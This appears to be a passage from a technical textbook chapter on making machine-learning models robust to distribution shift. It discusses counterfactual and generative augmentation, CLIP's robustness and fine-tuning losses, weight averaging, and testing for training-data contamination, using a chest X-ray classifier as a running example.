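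Counterfactual augmentation fails if the edits change too few features. Suppose a film review contains the words "I nearly walked out". If editors change only the adjectives, this phrase will appear equally often with positive and negative labels, and the model will learn to ignore a useful sign of a bad film. Joshi and He described this problem in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2022). They also found that the edits can strengthen existing spurious correlations. In sentence pairs like those in MNLI, for example, editors may create contradictions by adding still more negations. They recommend more varied edits, which cost more when people write them.

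Language models make edits easier to produce, but somebody still has to check the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava found that 6% of their accepted edits had wrong labels. At that rate, 10,000 edited training examples would include about 600 with wrong labels.

Counterfactual data can also come from recordings of events. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of actions. If two objects don't affect each other at a given moment, the first object's motion from one recording can be combined with the second object's motion from another. In the video game Pong, this more than doubled the effective size of the data set. But adding five invented transitions for each real one worked slightly worse than adding three, because the mix of situations became too different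 from the mix in the real data.

### Images and text from generative models

Image generators, including the diffusion models behind most current text-to-image systems, can produce examples that simple transformations cannot. A developer might request 500 pictures of waterbirds in a forest and label them all "waterbird". This assumes that each picture shows what the prompt asked for.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation succeeded in the 2026 reproducibility study, which is encouraging for cases where real examples are scarce. But a separate teacher labelled the generated images, so the result doesn't show how well such images work when the generator also supplies the labels.

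A generator also learns the biases of its own training data. If developers train one on Waterbirds, its samples should show the same correlation between bird and background as the originals, no matter how many it produces. Developers can change the proportions by requesting waterbirds on land, but the generator has only 56 such examples to learn from and may just produce variations on them. A generator trained on billions of web images is more likely to produce varied birds because it draws on information from outside the data set. It would probably help far less with chest X-rays from scanner D.

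Generated images can also create a new shortcut, because they often contain faint artefacts. If the developers generate images only for the rare group, the artefacts will predict that group's label, and a network can learn to detect them. It would then do well on generated test images and badly on real ones. Generating images for every class in equal numbers removes the correlation, and testing only on real images would reveal any that remains. Ordinary transformations need the same care, because adding noise only to the pneumonia X-rays would make noise a sign of pneumonia.

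Training generators on the output of earlier generators can gradually erase rare cases, which Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call *model collapse*. For example, suppose we estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from 100 samples, draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The spread shrinks slightly each round on average, and after 100 rounds the variance is typically about 36% of the original. The tails, which contain the unusual patients and rare groups that robustness depends on, disappear first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the collapse doesn't happen if the real data stay in the training set and synthetic data accumulate beside them. Repeated training is therefore a small risk for developers who generate one batch of images and keep all their real ones, and the generator's bias is a greater concern.

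### A procedure for choosing augmentations

The X-ray developers should start from their robustness claim rather than from a list of popular methods. First they list the changes they expect between scanners and hospitals, then write each one as a transformation and note where its assertion would become false:

| Expected change | Transformation | When the label becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker exposure | Lower the contrast | A faint shadow on the lung disappears |
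| Noisier detector | Add noise | The noise hides the signs of infection |
| Patient slumped in bed | Rotate and shift slightly | Part of a lung leaves the frame |
| Inverted colours, as at Mount Sinai | Swap black and white | Never, because the swap is reversible |
| Different metal markers | Cover or move the marker | The patch covers part of a lung |

If a hospital can provide unlabelled images from scanner D, they will show how much noise and contrast to aim for. Covering the markers, as in the last row, may not help much, because it would leave the many other clues Zech's team found to which hospital an image came from.

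Next, a radiologist should read a sample of images altered at the strongest setting, without seeing the original labels. If none of 300 images has a wrong label, the true error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Radiologists also disagree about unaltered X-rays, so the sample should include some of those for comparison. The check has to cover each class separately, since a change that is harmless for healthy lungs may hide a small infection.

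The developers can then tune the strength of each transformation by training separate models without it, with a mild version and with a strong version. They should choose the strength by comparing the models' sensitivity on the withheld family of changes and on the worst group, with specificity fixed at 90%. Repeating the runs with several seeds will show whether the differences between strengths are larger than the variation between seeds.

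Before release, the developers should compare the chosen model with the mildly augmented one on every class and group, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, counting false alarms as well as missed cases. If the model misses more pneumonia in bedridden patients, they may find the cause by looking at its errors in the other groups, because the transformation that needs weakening may be the one applied to a different group. The final test still needs real, labelled X-rays from scanners A to D, because simulating scanner D tests the model only against the developers' guess about that scanner.

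## When to pretrain on broader data

Augmentation covers only the changes that developers think of. Training a network first on a large, varied dataset (*pretraining*) and then on a smaller set of examples for the task (*fine-tuning*) might also protect against changes they didn't think of.

The earlier example with two animals shows why variety could reduce reliance on a shortcut. The background agreed with the label in 95% of images and the shape in 90%, so the best predictor relied more on the background. Suppose a web collection shows the same animals in so many places that the background agrees only 60% of the time. The background's log-odds fall from 2.94 to ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, which is below the 2.20 for shape, so the best predictor now relies more on shape. But if developers then fine-tune the network on the original images, the background becomes the better feature again, and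 the network may go back to relying on it.

### Why CLIP kept its accuracy

Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Training uses a *contrastive loss*, which makes each image's output more similar to its own caption's output than to other captions' outputs. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picks the closest match. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

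*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the original CLIP paper, reports that zero-shot CLIP's robustness gap is up to 75% smaller than that of standard ImageNet models. On ImageNetV2, for example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses 6.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes, judging each by effective robustness (accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts):

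| Possible cause | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Random subsets of one training set, in earlier studies | Accuracy changed, effective robustness didn't |
| Captions in training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier on the same 463,622 ImageNet images | Nearly the same robustness |
| Captions in use | Over 100 experiments with different wordings | No real gain |
| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods on ImageNet images | Little or no gain |
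| Training distribution | ImageNet and YFCC, a set of 15 million Flickr images | Models trained on YFCC were more robust |

For the second comparison, they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users had attached to the ImageNet photographs. For the last, they pretrained a network on the YFCC images without any captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name, which they used as the label. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on YFCC. Removing nearly all the language therefore lowered accuracy under shift by about one point.

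This is good evidence that the images matter more than the captions, although these models were far less accurate than OpenAI's. The training method may still contribute. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) found that both CLIP and ordinary classifiers became more robust with more varied data, but CLIP consistently did better. Fang's result also doesn't show which property of the training distribution helps.

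### Had the model seen similar images?

One possibility is that CLIP had already trained on images like those in the tests. Two common tests are ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A dataset collected from the web probably includes many images of both kinds.

OpenAI's training set for CLIP is private, so researchers use LAION-400M, a public web collection of similar size, to study whether CLIP generalizes well mainly because its training data resembles the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with nothing similar in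 LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

Researchers tested how much CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-Sketch depends on training images that closely match the test sketches. They took a deduplicated half of LAION and added the ImageNet training images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary test images would score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

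However, deleting a sketch of a dog leaves sketches of cats in the training set. In their second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the images in a similarly pruned collection were still renditions, such as sketches. They therefore trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and used them to build a training set of 57 million photographs and to clean the test sets. The table compares CLIP models trained on 57 million images each.

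| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, to 17.8%. Even that figure may be too high, because the filter was tuned to a precision of 98%, which would leave about a million images in the training set that aren't clearly photographs. The loss was similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so collecting more photographs seems unlikely to fix it.

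The first study's finding that near-duplicates explain little still holds, but CLIP's skill with drawings depends heavily on training on drawings. Its robustness to new photographs held up in both studies. The photographs-only model had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on the unfiltered collection. This robustness could still come from exposure to similar images in training, since web photographs include odd angles and backgrounds, and neither study removed all of those.

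### Choosing and mixing sources

Kempf and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly, on a smaller scale. They trained CLIP on different mixtures of images and tested it on sketches of certain classes. The other styles in the table are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick drawings.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
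| The same, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Other styles, plus sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Variety in the training data helped the model with a style it had never seen, but examples of that style helped more. Adding sketches of only some classes gave slightly worse results than adding none. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. The X-ray developers could create the same problem by collecting images from scanner D for only some diagnoses.

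Adding data sources does not always make a model more robust. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web sources, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while on ImageNetV2 the models from all six sources followed the same line.

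For each shift, a mixture of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had effective robustness between those of the two sources. The same was true of a mixture of all 30 million pairs, so the weaker source had diluted the stronger one. A model trained on the larger mixture may still be at least as accurate on shifted images as one trained on the stronger source alone, because extra data can raise accuracy without raising effective robustness.

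Dilution is compatible with the gains from adding renditions to photographs, because in both cases a new source helps when it suits the shift better than the existing data do. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gives roughly the effective robustness of a model trained on both. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source by training a model on that source alone and averaging its outputs with the existing model's, before committing to a full pretraining run on the combined data.

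### What fine-tuning can lose

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss by fine-tuning a large CLIP model on ImageNet. "Average under shift" is the average across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 77.7% | 73.4% |
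| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Average of first and third | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning every layer raised accuracy by 9.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.8 points on average under distribution shift and by 12.3 on ImageNet-A. It did raise accuracy on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. Smaller CLIP models followed the same pattern in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024), where average accuracy under shift fell from 58.4% to 52.8% for one model and from 48.7% to 44.2% for another.

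The usual validation score may not reveal a loss of robustness. Wortsman and colleagues found two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracies under distribution shift that differed by as much as 8 points.

It isn't clear why this happens. One theory is that fine-tuning changes a network's features for familiar images more than for shifted ones, so the new last layer no longer suits the shifted images. Earlier researchers found support for this in a different pretrained network, but *Lipsum-FT* (2024) reports that CLIP's features don't change more for familiar images.

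The last row of the table shows a simple remedy. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks:

θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ holds the zero-shot weights, θ₁ holds the fine-tuned weights, and α is 0.5 in the table. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, the combined network uses 0.4. The combined network beat both originals on ImageNet and on the average under shift, and it takes no more computing to run than either one. Averaging works here because fine-tuning started from the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight path between the two sets of weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from random weights normally gives a useless model.

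Even a robust pretrained model can need fine-tuning. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on the satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. Averaging its weights with those of the fine-tuned model still improved on fine-tuning alone under distribution shift, by 3.5 points on the satellite images and 6.2 points on the wildlife images.

### What counts as out-of-distribution now

Researchers who train on ImageNet can inspect their training distribution. The developers of commercial models often don't disclose theirs, and they train in several stages on different data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) therefore defines the term separately for each stage k. An input x is out-of-distribution for that stage if, for example,

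p_k(x) < τ_k

where p_k is the distribution of that stage's data and τ_k is a chosen threshold. An X-ray from scanner D could be familiar from pretraining but absent from the fine-tuning data. The definition is clear, but nobody outside the company can estimate p_k for undisclosed data.

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing accuracy on two related test sets, whatever the model trained on. The X-ray claim already rests on such a comparison, between the reference scanner and the other four. This can show that accuracy is stable across scanners, but not whether that stability comes from general skill or earlier exposure. For language models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the distribution includes users' goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule. A model that does well on single exam questions may therefore do worse in a long conversation, even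 on the same subject.

Old image tests have become less informative for models trained on web data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that web collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed images like those in ImageNet-C. It introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 vision models as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many models found the distortions difficult, but the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants. Results on artificial distortions like these are weak evidence of how models handle natural shift.

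More recent tests use unaltered images. *OODBench* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested (a model that handles both images and text) scored significantly lower on its hard shifted images than on familiar ones. A scoring model chose the shifted images, so some of the drop may come from selecting difficult examples, as with ImageNet-A. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests models on natural images that tend to mislead them, including some that contain misleading text. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, did best overall, while CLIP models made more robust in other ways could be more vulnerable to such images.

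### Testing after the cut-off or on private data

With language models, the main worry is that the test questions were in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-baseline, a large public collection of web text, and found contamination in 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Testers can avoid this by using material from after the model's *cut-off*, the date when its training data end. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models' forecasts of events and found that accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions resolved before a model's cut-off than on later ones. The ranking of models also changed considerably on the later questions, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the two rankings.

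Since training cut-offs differ, *WorldReasoner* (2026) filters the questions separately for each model. It filters by the date a question's events began rather than the date they were resolved, because a model's training data may cover an election campaign but not the result.

A drop after the cut-off does not prove that a model had memorised the older questions, because the newer ones may be harder. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine current models on puzzles that people had posted online. All nine did worse on the newest puzzles than on those from 2020 or earlier, by 6 to 24 points. But there were just 56 new puzzles, and only the three largest drops exceeded twice their standard error. Two of those three were for Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7, whose training data extend past the dates of the new puzzles, so their drops can't be read as an effect of exposure.

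The absence of a drop does not show that a test is clean, either. In *Test of Time* (2025), GPT-4 scored 1.0 point lower on questions about events after its cut-off than on earlier ones. When another model reworded the questions without changing the answers, GPT-4 scored 2.8 points higher on the later ones. The wording of the questions can therefore hide or even reverse a drop.

A more convincing test would take some extra work:

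1. Find the latest cut-off for any stage of training, including updates after release, and collect only examples that first appeared after it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date alone doesn't make a test set clean, so search for older copies too.
2. Alternatively, use a private source, such as a hospital archive that nobody has published. Run the model on the hospital's own computers, or get an agreement that the supplier won't train on the images.
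3. Collect an older set in the same way and test both sets on a second model whose cut-off precedes them. If that model does 6 points worse on the newer set and the model of interest does 10 points worse, exposure might explain 4 points. The rest probably reflects harder questions.
4. Keep part of the new data unused for the final test.

The X-ray developers need images from particular scanners with reliable diagnoses, so they will find private images easier to use than recent ones. They shouldn't assume that the NIH X-rays are absent from a web-trained model's training data, because those images have been public for years.

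### Choosing a starting model

A pretrained model is usually the better starting point when labelled examples are scarce and its training data include the kinds of shift that the robustness claim covers. If it already does well on the shifted examples without fine-tuning, the developers may need to change it very little. The case for using a pretrained model is weaker when the task is specialised, as CLIP's results on satellite images suggest.

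The developers of the X-ray classifier could compare three starting points: random weights, a network pretrained on general web images, and one pretrained on X-rays from many hospitals. The X-ray pretraining seems most promising, since direct examples of a style helped CLIP more than general variety did. The developers should give all three the same fine-tuning data and tuning budget, and judge them by the robustness claim.

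If the original model can already do the task, the developers should run the same stress tests before and after fine-tuning. If it can't, they can compare a version with only the last layer fine-tuned against one with every layer fine-tuned. If accuracy under shift falls, they can try a lower learning rate or average the weights, choosing α on labelled shifted images that they don't use in the final test. They still need to repeat the run with several seeds, because the speech recognisers differed in robustness even though they shared the same pretrained weights.

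A pretrained model can also bring biases that are absent from the developers' own data:

- **Writing in the image.** A model trained on captions may respond to words or letters in a picture. The developers can check this by swapping the left-right markers on the X-rays, as DeGrave's team did.
- **Signs of the source.** A network pretrained on pooled hospital data may already distinguish the hospitals, as Zech's did. If scanner D's images resemble those from a hospital with many pneumonia cases, the model could produce false alarms there.
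- **Associations between people and labels.** A pretrained network may link gender with occupation, as BERT did. Comparing errors by sex, age and ethnicity across two different pretrained networks is more likely to reveal such a problem than testing several fine-tuned copies of one.
- **Missing groups.** A web collection may contain few X-rays of bedridden patients, or none. The developers can't check this if the supplier keeps its data secret, so they need enough labelled images of these patients to measure sensitivity directly.
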